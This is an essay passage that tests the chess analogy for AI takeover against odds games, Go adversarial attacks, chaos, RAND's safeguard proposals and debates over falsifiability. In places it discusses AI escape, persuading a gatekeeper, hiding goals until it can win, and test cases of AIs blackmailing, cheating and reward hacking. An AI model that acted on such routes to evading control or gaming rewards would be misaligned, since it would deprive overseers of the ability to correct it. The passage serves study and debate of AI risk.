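The Stockfish developers consider it almost impossible to measure the gap by having people play the engine, because a human would have to play long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins. If the gap is 846 points and the human's only successes are draws, getting five of them would take about 330 games. If the gap is 1,200 points, five draws would take about 2,500 games. The 0.992 is therefore an extrapolation, and the true figure could be noticeably different. It is still safe to predict that Stockfish would win a match, since humans score against it so rarely that the gap is hard to measure.

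### How often do people find the engine's move?

The one-in-a-trillion figure assumes that every move is equally easy to guess, but some chess moves are easier to guess than others. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has spent years measuring how often human players choose the same moves as strong chess programs. His slides, *Four Data Science Curveballs*, use two measures. The first is how often a player picks the move that the program lists first, and the second also counts moves that the program rates as equally good.

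Regan's work is best known for its use in catching cheats, which is a practical application of Vinge's principle. Anyone who could consistently predict a much stronger player's moves would have to be that strong themselves, so when a grandmaster's moves match a chess program's too often, the most likely explanation is that the grandmaster is consulting a program.

In *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, Regan warns against simply counting how often a player's moves match a program's. A match is much less significant when one move clearly stands out than when many moves have nearly equal value. In one case, Regan set aside the uninformative moves and had only six left. Four were significant matches and two were clear mistakes, a record he judged "indistinguishable from random".

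A perfect run of guesses is even less likely if some moves are harder to guess than others. Suppose someone is still right half the time on average, but has an 80% chance of guessing each of 20 easier moves and a 20% chance of guessing each of 20 harder ones. The chance of guessing all 40 falls from about one in a trillion to about one in 8,000 trillion, because the harder moves lower it more than the easier moves raise it.

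Regan's model can't predict a player's move with certainty either. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) explains that it gives every legal move a probability, based on how strong programs value the moves and on how skilled the player is. The model therefore relies on programs much stronger than the people it predicts, and a human trying to predict Stockfish has no such help. Regan later expanded the model and found that it fitted the data 5 to 50 times more sharply but gave almost no chance to some moves that people had played. Anyone who hopes to improve RandomBlue by ruling out moves that look bad faces the same problem, because a forecaster who rules out moves confidently enough will sometimes rule out the one that the player makes.

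### Games with a ceiling

Arbital grants an exception for subjects that are extremely simple and sufficiently closed, because people may already know the best way to play. The standard example is noughts and crosses, which lasts at most nine moves and in which a careful player can always force a draw. *What is Vinge's principle?*, an introductory explanation of the idea, describes this as a "ceiling" on how good anyone can be. A superintelligence would be no better at the game than a sensible adult. Both halves of the chess comparison would fail, because the adult could predict that each of the superintelligence's moves would be one of a few good ones, and the superintelligence wouldn't win.

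Whether a game is simple depends on who is playing. A four-year-old who hasn't yet learned to block a row of three in noughts and crosses will lose to an adult over and over without seeing why, so for that child the game is still complicated enough for a stronger player to win.

Chess is far too complicated for people to play perfectly, but the best programs may be approaching perfect play. Stockfish's developers report that when top programs of similar strength start from a balanced position, nearly all of their games end in draws. They describe a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing victory. That result corresponds to a gap of about 60 Elo points. Someone watching any single game of that match could have been fairly confident that the stronger program wouldn't lose, but a bet on it to win would have failed about four times out of five. To get fewer draws, testers start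 the programs from positions that already favour one side.

So a weaker player doesn't always need to match a stronger one to survive. If a game ends in a draw when both sides play well, the weaker player only has to play well. No human can reliably do that against Stockfish from the normal starting position, so the comparison works for people and Stockfish, but it works less well for two top programs.

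The exception also requires the game to be closed, meaning that nothing outside it can affect the result. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The novice knows this because the program has no arms and can only choose moves. An adult can count on a draw at noughts and crosses as long as the opponent has no other way to win, such as bribing the scorekeeper.

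## Does the chess comparison hold outside chess?

A club player can be sure of losing to Stockfish, but whether humanity would lose to a superintelligence depends on how closely a real conflict would resemble a chess game. Critics have found many differences, some of which help humanity and some of which help the AI.

### A forecast without a record

Forecasts that Stockfish will win at chess are reliable because its rating is based on thousands of games. There is no such record of contests between AI and humanity, so a forecast that the AI would win lacks that kind of evidence.

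Advocates can reply that nobody could supply such a record, because the first case might also be the last. They can point instead to related records, such as those of humans against other animals, armies with guns against armies with spears, and AI against people in one skill after another. These records are relevant but need interpreting. Better-armed armies have often won, but the United States lost in Vietnam. How well AI does at one skill is also a poor guide to how well it will do at another.

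Even in chess, which people have studied for centuries, they forecast badly when only the starting position changes. One online critic, arguing that superintelligence isn't omnipotence, started from an estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. By that estimate, a program rated 3500 would play like a 1500 without its queen, and any grandmaster should beat it easily. Programmers have since built engines for playing without a queen, and in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, these are roughly level with humans rated about 2350. The critic is probably still right about slow games, but the estimate was some 850 points too low for blitz.

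This supports the objection, because forecasts about a conflict with no record deserve even less trust. But it should not reassure sceptics much, since the mistake was to underestimate the machine.

### No rule book

The rules of chess define every legal move and make the two players opponents. Real life has no such rules, so the claim that an AI would be in conflict with people needs a separate argument.

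Real conflicts have no fixed set of moves, which seems at first to favour the AI. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, titotal observes that they involve secret information, new technology, betrayal and far more possible strategies than chess, and thinks these all favour the more intelligent side.

But fixed rules also help a machine learn. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* gives two reasons why AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, was so successful. A chess player has few legal moves, and a program can return to an earlier position and try something different. An AI couldn't undo a failed coup and try again. It could practise in simulations, but they would be only as accurate as its understanding of the people and institutions involved. So outside chess, an AI would have more possible moves but fewer ways to find out which of them work.

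### How much is a rook worth?

A chess game starts with equal forces, whereas a conflict between AI and humanity would start with people controlling the factories, the armies and the power stations. Chess players can study unequal forces through odds games, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces.

Titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, played the chess engine Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed. This was a response to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it played without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. When it played without a rook, Stockfish won about 20 games in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed some 30 more to get a win.

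The winning method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. Players conventionally count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so a full army is worth 39. Against an opponent without a queen, the player leads 39 to 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the lead is 27 to 18, or 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. Titotal concluded that brains don't always beat brawn, because an amateur with an extra queen can beat Stockfish.

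That result depended heavily on the choice of engine. Stockfish looks for the best move against strong replies, so when it is a queen down it doesn't set traps that only a weak player would fall into. Volunteers working on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, have built bots that set such traps. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the first version was ordinary Leela with a setting called contempt, which makes the program allow for weaker replies. Neural networks trained for particular handicaps later proved much stronger. People who later reviewed titotal's essay thought these bots had severely undermined its main result.

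Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, has described many of their games. The table gives some of the results.

| Leela starts without | Human opponent | Time per player | Games | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | players in the world top 50 | blitz | 80 | 4% |
| a knight | Hikaru Nakamura (2792 in late 2026) | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 16 | 12.5% |
| a knight | Alex Lenderman (about 2500) | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 24 | 15% |
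| a rook | grandmasters in the world top 50 (average 2714) | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 59 | 25% |
| a rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14 | 32% |
| a rook | strong club players and masters (average 2166) | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 31 | 29% |
| a queen, against an opponent without a knight | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700 in blitz) | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 34 | 59% |

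Kaufman, posting as lkaufman, reported that Nakamura won the first of the 16 knight games and then lost 13, including ten in a row. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Nakamura expected the missing rook to make a bigger difference than it did. Xiong's result comes from a public challenge that offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Kaufman writes in *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed, and only Xiong came out ahead. Wins against Leela generally took more than 70 moves.

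Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports the strictest test, held at a chess club on 29 November 2025 with 19 human players, prize money and precautions against cheating. Leela played 31 slow games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5, for a performance rating of 2321. It moved at blitz speed throughout and played up to a dozen games at once. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% or more.

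These games show that skill can make up for a much larger shortage of resources than most players would have guessed. Engines have also become better at overcoming a handicap. About ten years ago, the best engine was roughly level with ordinary grandmasters in blitz when it started without a knight. Now even the world's elite barely score at that handicap. A safety margin that is enough for one generation of AI may therefore be too small for the next.

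They also show that resources still matter a lot. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2600 is an even match for Leela when Leela starts without a knight. If the rating formula carries over to odds games, which is uncertain, Carlsen at 2804 would score about 76% in such games. The same formula gives him less than 1% against Stockfish when both sides start with all their pieces.

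Time was as important as material. Playing without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters, but almost 600 points lower in Jerusalem, where the humans had hours to think. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that in an odds game, extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one. By analogy, humanity would do better in a conflict that took years than in one that took days, and an AI that thinks faster than people would have a reason to act quickly.

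A weaker player can also aim for a draw. A forum member with an online rating of 2082 played 14 games against the bot, which started without a rook, and lost nine but drew five. In several of the draws, he blocked the position with pawns and then shuffled his king until the moves repeated. It helped that the bot tends to accept repetition when it is still well behind. He scored little more than half of what Nakamura had, but he was a far weaker player. Humanity's equivalent of a draw might be containing or deterring an AI without defeating it.

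None of this shows how large humanity's advantage would be. Critics of titotal's experiment complained that the handicap at which an amateur beats Stockfish is almost no evidence of the handicap at which people would beat an AI, and titotal largely agreed. A newly built AI that owned nothing would be much worse off than an engine without a queen because, as titotal points out, it would struggle to outthink a missile headed for its server farm.

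The main weakness of the analogy is that captured pieces leave the board in chess, while real resources can change hands. Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, is a closer match because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. An AI could earn money, break into computers, hire people or persuade them to change sides, and people can also capture an AI's servers. The starting position is therefore less decisive than in chess, and a lot depends on how much an AI could gain before anyone noticed.

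### Predicting a pinball

Some things are impossible to predict, however clever the predictor is. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows this with a simplified machine in which a ball bounces between three round discs without friction.

Because the discs are curved, two balls that strike one at slightly different points leave at slightly different angles and move further apart as they travel. If each disc has radius R and the gap between discs is L, every bounce multiplies the distance between the two paths by at least 2L/R. Heninger uses a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, which makes the factor 5. If someone knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty is 5¹² times larger, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc.

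Measuring the ball a million times more precisely would let someone predict only eight or nine more bounces, and quantum physics prevents measurements much finer than the width of an atom.

Heninger's example is part of a larger study of chaos, the technical term for this rapid growth of small errors. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that a superintelligence might be little better than people at a task either because the task is as easy as noughts and crosses or because it is too hard for anyone. Their example of the second is long-range weather forecasting, where simulations become useless after about ten days. They suspect that some human behaviour is just as hard to predict, which would make it harder for an AI to manipulate people precisely.

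Heninger anticipated the objection that some people are much better at pinball than others. Experts catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where they know what it will do, so they rarely have to predict the chaotic part. One reader in the comments on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* thought this conceded the whole argument, because controlling the ball is what matters. Engineers likewise keep the turbulent plasma in a fusion reactor in place by correcting it very quickly, without predicting it far ahead. The reader added that anyone who badly needed a high score could pay an expert to play, steer the ball with a magnet, or open up the machine and change its settings.

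A capable agent can get what it wants in a chaotic world, but only if it keeps watching and correcting, and in a conflict other people would be correcting in the opposite direction. A commenter on *The Power of Intelligence* pointed out that opponents who respond quickly can cancel a clever nudge with much less intelligence than it took to plan. This makes a takeover by a single perfectly aimed nudge implausible. An AI that kept intervening would be more likely to succeed, but people would also have more opportunities to notice it.

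Missing information is a related problem, and it was the main obstacle to nanotechnology, where only laboratory work could supply the answers. In the pinball discussion, one participant argued that most stories of AI doom fail because a machine can't build a new weapon without getting information from experiments. Another replied that an AI "doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans", and gave the example of mRNA vaccines, which people can design in two days. The example also supports the first participant, because people then need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve the vaccine. Faster thinking would shorten only the design stage, which is already short. An AI that didn't care about safety could skip the approval, but it would still have to manufacture its design and find out whether it works.

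### Humans with engines of their own

The rules of chess forbid a person playing Stockfish from consulting another copy of it. No such rule would stop humanity from using AI to write secure software, watch for attacks and plan its defence.

Barak and Edelman's argument centres on a distinction between AIs that do short tasks, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, and AIs that pursue strategies over years. They argue that a takeover would need the second kind, and that people facing it would have the first kind to help them. They compare this contest to one between two companies that both have AI engineers and advisers, one led by a human and the other by an AI.

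Barak and Edelman expect an AI chief executive to have little advantage, because the further ahead anyone plans, the more chance and other people's decisions interfere, until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb. They cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above but earned only a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if raw intelligence were the key to running large organisations, the people in charge would come from the top 0.1%.

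The Swedish figures are weak evidence about superintelligence, because they cover only the narrow range of human ability. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from about 0.4 above average at the smallest companies in the data, which points the other way. Boards may also choose leaders for qualities that have little to do with how useful intelligence would be in the job.

Barak and Edelman mention another fact in a footnote that is awkward for their argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, a team of a human and an engine could consistently beat engines playing alone, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything. They could answer that chess is a short task by their definition and that the human would still be useful in setting long-term strategy, but whether humans would still be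 useful for that is what is in dispute.

A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs only one long-range plan that people can't match, so the essay would have to show that every such plan fails. Part of the essay is also out of date. They wrote it in the time of GPT-3, when reinforcement learning (training by reward) had achieved little outside games. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents for long, complicated work, so fewer people would expect AI to stick to short tasks.

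People would also have to be able to trust their AI helpers. If one company trained both the rogue AI and the AI guarding the power grid, both could have the same flaw. The argument works best if the helpers are weaker, simpler or different enough to fail separately.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI could have great capability but little power if people didn't let it act. This difference doesn't arise in chess, because the rules give both players the same number of moves, so a stronger player can always use its strength. An AI that only gives advice depends on people to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to keep capability from turning into power, rather than rely on making AIs well-behaved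 for safety.

The chess comparison leaves out humans' advantage in resources, but people may give that advantage away. Companies have commercial reasons to let AIs act on their own, just as they had reasons to connect them to the internet. One participant in the pinball discussion compared resources to the extra stones that a weaker Go player receives at the start, and complained that people who don't worry about AI are "actively trying to give the AIs as many stones as they can". A capable AI might also gain power through deception. Whether capability leads to power depends on companies, governments and security, and chess provides no evidence about these.

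### Superhuman players have blind spots

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo won its first three games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. In the fourth game Lee, though the weaker player, made a move that AlphaGo had failed to predict. The program had given this move, his 78th, a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo then played a series of poor moves and resigned, but it won the fifth game and took the match four games to one.

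Later attacks on Go programs were repeatable, whereas Lee's win may have been luck. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was bad at Go in general. Its main trick was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and then to surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The trick also worked on other strong programs and was simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, used it to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

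Researchers then tried to fix the weakness in three ways. They trained KataGo on positions containing the trick, trained it against a succession of new attackers, and replaced the type of neural network it used. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the same trick.

These results show that a player can be far stronger on average and still lose consistently to a particular strategy. The attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of the program that didn't learn from its defeats, an advantage that humanity might not have against an AI. Developers have a similar advantage before they release an AI, because they can test copies of it for weaknesses. After release, an AI that had learned about an attack could change its behaviour, and a single mistake might leave people unable to try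 again.

Stockfish, too, misjudges some positions that people judge correctly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through, while Black can safely move the king back and forth. People see at once that it's a draw. Stockfish rates it as winning for White until it looks far enough ahead to reach the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Leela, another chess engine, does no better on such positions. These positions are rare enough that Stockfish's developers haven't made them a priority, and human players still lose to Stockfish. The essay concludes that an AI could be worse than people at some things and still win a fight for control of the future.

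*Strange intelligence* is a philosophical term for abilities this uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that failures at seemingly obvious tasks don't prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excellent performance on one kind of task doesn't prove broad ability. The first point answers sceptics who dismiss an AI because of a silly mistake. The second limits the chess comparison, because an AI's skill at chess doesn't prove that it could take over.

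A blind spot would save humanity only if people found it in time, could exploit it repeatedly, and could steer the conflict towards it. In Go, a player can do that on a board with 361 points. Nobody knows whether people could do the same against an AI that could choose where to fight.

### Winning with familiar moves

Some sceptics think advocates exaggerate how mysterious a superior player's methods are. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, yet it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Researchers who examined its neural network found many concepts that human players use. Experts can follow most of its moves, although they sometimes have to play out a few variations first. Leela's wins in Jerusalem also came from complications that masters can usually work out if they have enough time.

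A club player can predict that Stockfish will protect its king, fight for the centre and take undefended pieces, even though the player can't list its next ten moves. People might be able to make similar predictions about an AI, which would have to get its energy from the same few sources that people use. A superintelligence might design a better power station than any human could, but people would probably recognise it as a power station.

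Advocates can answer that a defender has to find a move beforehand, which is much harder than following it afterwards. Superhuman chess may also resemble human play because chess is relatively simple. In noughts and crosses, perfect play looks the same whether it comes from a person or a machine. Superhuman play is mostly familiar in chess, but in Go, AlphaGo and its successors led professionals to change how they opened the game. If richer games leave more room for unfamiliar strategies, the real world should leave the most. But three games are little evidence for a trend, and real strategies have to obey physical limits that board games don't have.

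"Nobody can predict how it would win" is true of an AI's exact moves, but some of what it would do is predictable. Those predictions help people watch for warning signs, such as an AI acquiring computers that nobody assigned to it. They are less useful for stopping a plan that depends on a detail people have missed.

### Safeguards that intelligence can't break

If no amount of intelligence can do certain things, people might build defences that rely on those limits. Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer this as a hypothesis in their October 2025 RAND paper on safeguards. They want security engineers to treat a superintelligence as an extremely capable attacker that is still bound by the limits of computation, information and physics, though they don't expect a perfect defence.

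To illustrate the idea, they imagine Alice and Bob exchanging a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob take their secret keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and change to stronger codes. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and that they use only once. Without the key, the scrambled text fits every possible message of that length equally well, so a superintelligence has no pattern to find.

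The one-time pad works like a drawn game of noughts and crosses, but Alice and Bob are outside the game, and AIvan could try to trick one of them into revealing the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater respond that persuasion is unreliable and risks detection, and that a system can require several people to approve an action. If an AI had an independent 10% chance of persuading each of three people, its chance of persuading all three would be 0.1%. But if the same argument or forged order would work on all three, the chance could remain close to 10%.

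*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* agrees that requiring several people is promising but finds the rest of the plan too optimistic, mainly because human attackers have already beaten many of the safeguards RAND recommends. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, reached machines that had no internet connection. Repeatedly re-evaluating security could take years, which people might not have if AI improves quickly. Somebody would also have to protect weapons, water, food, power stations and cars worldwide, when many of those in charge don't believe there is a danger.

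The reply also describes an experiment Yudkowsky ran more than a decade earlier. He played an AI confined to a box and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. He often succeeded, but sometimes the gatekeeper refused. This is some evidence that persuasion can defeat a safeguard but isn't certain to. Because a person played the AI, the experiment reveals little about how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

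RAND's hypothesis is most convincing for particular systems that people protect in advance. It is less helpful once an AI has escaped and copied itself to computers around the world. Vermeer, who thinks science allows strong defences, concluded in another paper that existing technical tools were unlikely to stop such an AI reliably. Disrupting the internet would cripple essential services and probably still miss some copies, and a specialised AI used to hunt the rogue one might itself get out of control.

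### What the comparison has to borrow

Chess supports a conditional claim, that if one side in a conflict is far stronger, people can expect it to win without knowing how. To reach the conclusion that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, advocates need several further premises:

- The AI's goals conflict with what people want.
- Its superiority extends to the skills that would decide a real conflict, including persuasion, long-range planning and getting results from experiments.
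- It starts with enough resources, or can gain them before people stop it.
- People's own AI tools don't make up the difference.
- People have no reliable way to hold out, such as a blind spot they can keep exploiting or a safeguard that intelligence can't break.

Even the strongest record in chess can't establish any of these. The evidence has to come from how AI systems behave, how well people secure what they want to protect, and how much companies and governments decide to let AIs do.

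## Can an answer without a mechanism be tested or acted on?

Nobody can directly test whether a superintelligence would defeat humanity, so anyone who argues from a stronger opponent has to rely on other evidence. Some critics think no such evidence exists, because the argument yields no predictions that people could check before the disaster. Others complain that even if the argument is sound, it offers no guidance on what to do.

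Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the first complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation could show it to be wrong. Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also makes predictions about systems earlier and weaker than a superintelligence, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence.

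The three run an AI company, Mechanize, and their essay opens with their critics' accusation that their work will destroy the world. Their stake in the question is a good reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent much of their careers warning about AI, so they aren't neutral either.

Most of the essay is about what AIs want, with little on how they might win. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited AIs blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things too. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares discount an AI's friendliness because its training rewarded it for sounding friendly. By that reasoning, they argue, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office.

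One part of the essay does bear on how a takeover could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before AI is strong enough to kill everyone and the time after. They argue that safety methods developed in the first period have to work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues ask why the change should be so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off, but it can't conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend time in the same middle range, where developers can notice problems and fix them.

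This is a reasonable objection to the idea of a single try, but it weakens the charge in the essay's title. If AIs do pass through a middle range, people can test the takeover theory there by checking whether some AIs resist control and some of the fixes fail.

In a paragraph-by-paragraph reply to the essay, a commenter who signs as S.K. described *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company improves one AI after another and misses the moment when they turn against it, because researchers can no longer read the AIs' reasoning. A story can't show that this will happen, but researchers can check every year whether they can still follow how the best AIs reason. S.K. notes that the scenario's creators would be more optimistic if researchers could.

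### Endpoints and the points in between

Barnett had made a similar complaint earlier, in an online comment on MIRI's plans for communicating with the public. He put the chance of doom from AI this century below 20%, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. He argued that anyone with a model good enough to support such confidence should be able to use it to make new predictions about the world before the disaster. Yudkowsky's answer was that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points, but Barnett wrote that this "seems like a cop-out".

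Other commenters gave examples in which the endpoint is easier to predict. Scientists can say something useful about the climate in 2100 but can't forecast the weather two months ahead. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict whether it will have decayed a minute from now, since the chance is 50%. But it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour, since the chance that it survives that long is ½⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

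A scientist with a forecast for 2100 usually has one for 2040 and 2070 as well. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can tell colleagues where to point their telescopes next week, even without knowing its colour. Physicists know an atom's half-life because they have watched enormous numbers of similar atoms decay, but nobody has watched even one superintelligence. It is therefore fair to ask advocates for some prediction on which their theory and a more optimistic one disagree, though not for a forecast of everything about AI between now and a takeover.

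### Being easy to refute

Yudkowsky had attacked the charge of unfalsifiability in a 2024 dialogue, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, a salesman promotes an investment scheme in which every customer who withdrew after two years has received 144% of their money. A critic suspects that the scheme pays old investors with new investors' money. The critic can't say when it will collapse, but puts the chance of collapse within two years at about 50%. The salesman calls this unfalsifiable and says his own promise to pay 144% again is bold, clear and easy to test.

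The critic replies by comparing two theories about a coin, one that it is fair and the other that it always lands heads. If the coin is fair, a single toss has a 50% chance of refuting the second theory and no chance of refuting the first. That is no reason to believe that coins found in the street always land heads. Yudkowsky argues that it is convenient for a belief to be easy to refute, but that some true beliefs are not.

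He's right about a single toss, but people can toss a coin more than once. A fair coin would land heads twenty times in a row about once in a million tries, and by then anyone should have stopped believing the coin was fair. An advocate who accepts the comparison should therefore be able to name a series of observations that would gradually lower their confidence.

Yudkowsky applies the dialogue to AI by sketching several stages. Early AIs are too simple to think about harming humanity. Later ones talk about it clumsily, and companies train them to stop. Still later ones have such goals but are clever enough to hide them, and the last ones act once they calculate that they will win. At the hiding stage, good behaviour is almost no evidence that an AI is friendly, because a scheming one would behave the same way. This may be true, but it also makes the theory hardest to check at that stage,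 which is what critics complain about.

A reviewer of Yudkowsky's dialogue looked for real people who argue, like the salesman, that AI won't kill anyone because it hasn't yet, and found none. Barnett and colleagues come fairly close when they point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting. But they also have a theory of why AI should stay safe. They argue that developers have much finer control over the goals an AI learns than evolution had over ours, because training adjusts every connection in an AI's network, while evolution could shape human brains only through genes. Yudkowsky doesn't answer this argument in the dialogue.

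Kokotajlo replied to Barnett's comment with a different defence. He argued that a theory can't be called unfalsifiable in isolation. If the pessimistic and optimistic theories predict the same things until it is too late, the optimistic one is just as untested, and its supporters can't count the fact that nothing has happened yet as a win. Another participant objected that the situation isn't symmetrical. "Jesus will return" and "Jesus will not return" are opposites, but only the second could be proven false tomorrow. Kokotajlo answered that each day without a return is a little evidence against the first.

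Suppose, for illustration, that the pessimistic theory implies a 5% chance each year that people catch an AI seriously trying to escape human control, and the optimistic theory implies 1%. Someone who starts out giving each theory a 50% chance should lower their confidence in the pessimistic one to about 40% after ten years in which no one catches an AI doing this. If people catch an AI trying in the first year, that confidence should instead rise to about 83%. Each year without an attempt being caught is weak evidence for the optimistic theory, so it takes many such years to balance one clear attempt.

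Agreeing on what counts as a clear attempt is the hard part. Under a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one commenter complained that when researchers produce worrying behaviour in a test, people dismiss the test as artificial. Both sides would do better to agree on the criteria before the test.

### Three premises to check

"The stronger player wins" is a prediction even without a mechanism. People can examine what it depends on before a conflict happens, including how capable AI systems are, what they pursue, and what they have access to.

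Evidence on capability is the easiest to find, but much of it is narrower than it looks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. This bears directly on the premise, but only for the systems that existed at the time, so somebody has to repeat the assessment for every new generation. The reports that Klare collected in August and September 2026, about AIs creating viruses not found in nature, concern one of the many skills a takeover might need. Leela's victories over grandmasters are hardly evidence about any skill except chess. The carbon-placing experiments of 2026 provide some evidence about one mechanism, but none about whether an AI could outplay people.

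S.K. used the capability premise to explain why nobody has seen an AI attempt a takeover. No known AI could survive on its own or win, so an AI that understood its situation would gain nothing by trying. That makes the lack of attempts weak evidence of good intentions. But this explanation relies on AIs judging their own chances correctly, and some should overestimate themselves and fail in public as they approach the level at which they could win. If AIs became far more capable and years went by without a botched attempt, that would be evidence against the pessimistic theory.

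Finding out what AIs pursue is harder. The virus research request that Anthropic blocked in 2026 is evidence of what a person wanted, so tests in which AIs cheat or blackmail are more relevant. A commenter under the repost pointed out that researchers knew about such behaviour before MIRI existed, though some people credit MIRI with foreseeing it. In a 1998 paper, a program got a reward for riding a simulated bicycle towards a target but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles near its starting point. In 2004 a Lego robot that got rewards for staying on a track learned to shuttle back and forth along one straight stretch. Similar behaviour in modern AIs supports the premise that training can produce something other than what the designers wanted, but it doesn't show that MIRI understands AI better than other researchers, because they expected it too.

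Whether an AI's drives are alien or human may not matter much here. Another commenter called the question a red herring, since a human with vastly superhuman abilities would also be dangerous if their preferences differed from everyone else's. A test of this premise should look for goals that conflict with what people want, whatever their source.

Access depends on permissions that companies grant and rules that governments write, so people can often check it directly. For example, on 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on synthetic DNA, which takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). The policy should then make one physical route somewhat harder for both AIs and people, but only in federally funded research. This is evidence about one kind of access, not about whether any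 AI would want to use it.

People who disagree about this sometimes try to settle it with a bet, but an ordinary bet doesn't work because an advocate who wins a bet on the end of the world can't spend the winnings. Two participants in the same discussion considered a bet in which the sceptic pays the advocate now, and the advocate pays back more in 2035 if the world is still normal. The sceptic calculated that the repayment would have to be at least 2.56 times the original sum. Money in shares would grow 1.92 times over nine years at 7.5% a year, and the sceptic divided that by 0.75 because he or she saw only a 75% chance of being repaid. They hadn't agreed on terms when the advocate put the matter off for a month or two. Such a bet would make both sides commit to a date, but it would test when AI transforms the world, and only very indirectly whether an AI would win a conflict.

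### Who has to prove what?

Sceptics often put the burden of proof on the people who warn about AI. They argue that cars, planes and electricity all became safer as people used them and fixed what went wrong, so we should expect the same method to work for AI until somebody shows otherwise. The people who give the warning think that anyone who proposes to build something more powerful than all of humanity, without being sure it will share human goals, should have to show that it's safe.

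Each side picks a default that puts the burden of proof on the other. A better rule is that everyone should support the claim they make. Someone who says that takeover is more than 80% likely needs much stronger evidence than someone who says that nobody can rule it out. A company that acts on the claim that it's safe to carry on should also give some evidence for it, even if its critics are vague. A claim that is hard to test may well be true, but anyone who is very confident in it should explain why.

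How much proof is enough also depends on the decision. S.K. imagined a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, and thought it would be wrong to build it. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 20% chance of crashing, even though a 20% chance of guilt is too low to convict a defendant. Critics who presume the takeover theory false until proven are using the wrong standard for a decision about safety.

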